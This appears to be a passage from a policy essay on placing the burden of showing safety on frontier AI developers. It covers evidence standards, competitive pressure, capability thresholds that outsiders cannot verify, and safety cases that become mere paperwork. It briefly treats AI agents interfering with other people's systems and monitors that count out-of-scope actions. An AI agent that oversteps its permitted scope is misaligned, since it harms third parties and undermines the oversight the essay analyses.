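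This staged approach works less well for products whose value comes from acting freely online. A regulator may have to accept weaker evidence for them, limit their permissions or keep them off the market. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference with other people's systems if the developer paid for the damage and could easily afford to, but not if the damage could be unlimited. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, wants a guarantee of no interference and thinks the difficulty of giving one is the developer's problem. Mowshowitz's position seems more workable for small, repairable harms, while Heelan's seems to make more sense for attacks that could spread across the internet.

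Florida's attorney general has asked a court to make OpenAI halt the development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails that third parties have approved. Without a stated test for approval, the company could not know what evidence would end the halt.

### Evidence or proof?

Some supporters would prefer a "burden of evidence", because "proof" sounds like certainty. Many people do hear it that way, although the ordinary civil standard of proof is far from certainty. But under a "burden of evidence", a developer could spend a month looking for problems, report finding none and claim to have met the burden. The choice of word matters less than whether the rule states the limit on risk, the confidence required and what happens if the evidence falls short. *Affirmative safety* calls for evidence that risk is below a set limit, which avoids most of the problem.

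### Would careful companies fall behind?

A developer that spends months on tests may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI says its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In December its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards under which companies would have to show adequate safeguards before any model passed a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards.

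The threshold also depends on measuring ability in the same way everywhere. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A company's reported figures could therefore stay below the threshold while its model became more dangerous.

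*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that openness can help careful firms compete. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. But every nuclear operator needs a licence, so none can gain an advantage by skipping the basic requirements. An AI developer, by contrast, might save on insurance and still lose the market to a rival that released its model six months earlier.

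The objection is therefore a good argument for applying the burden to all developers of similar models at the same time. It does little to justify exempting them all, since every developer could then point to the others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. The body could help with common tests, but it could not bind a company that refused to join.

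### Would paperwork replace safety?

The Nimrod's safety case showed that a company can produce a long document without making an aircraft safer. Frequent releases put added pressure on AI developers. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned and wrote in October that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* quotes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra supports that reply, but Robinson's criticism carries weight because he knew how the company produced its reports.

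Kierans and colleagues also warn against superficial compliance. They cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, which found that its governance encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while following formal procedures. OpenAI's written dissents are a sensible defence against this, as long as dissenters have enough time and are not punished for being right. The company also plans to make safety part of performance reviews. That could encourage managers to report problems, or to leave them unrecorded if they expect each problem to count against them.

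Mowshowitz worries that a list of risks will leave out those nobody has thought of, and he doubts that completing everything on OpenAI's list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. No format for a safety case can solve that problem, but a developer can make its case easier to disprove by including predictions. Suppose the case for a new agent predicts at most 10 out-of-scope actions per million tasks. If monitors find 600 per million in the first week, the case has failed, and the agent should be restricted until the developer can explain the difference.
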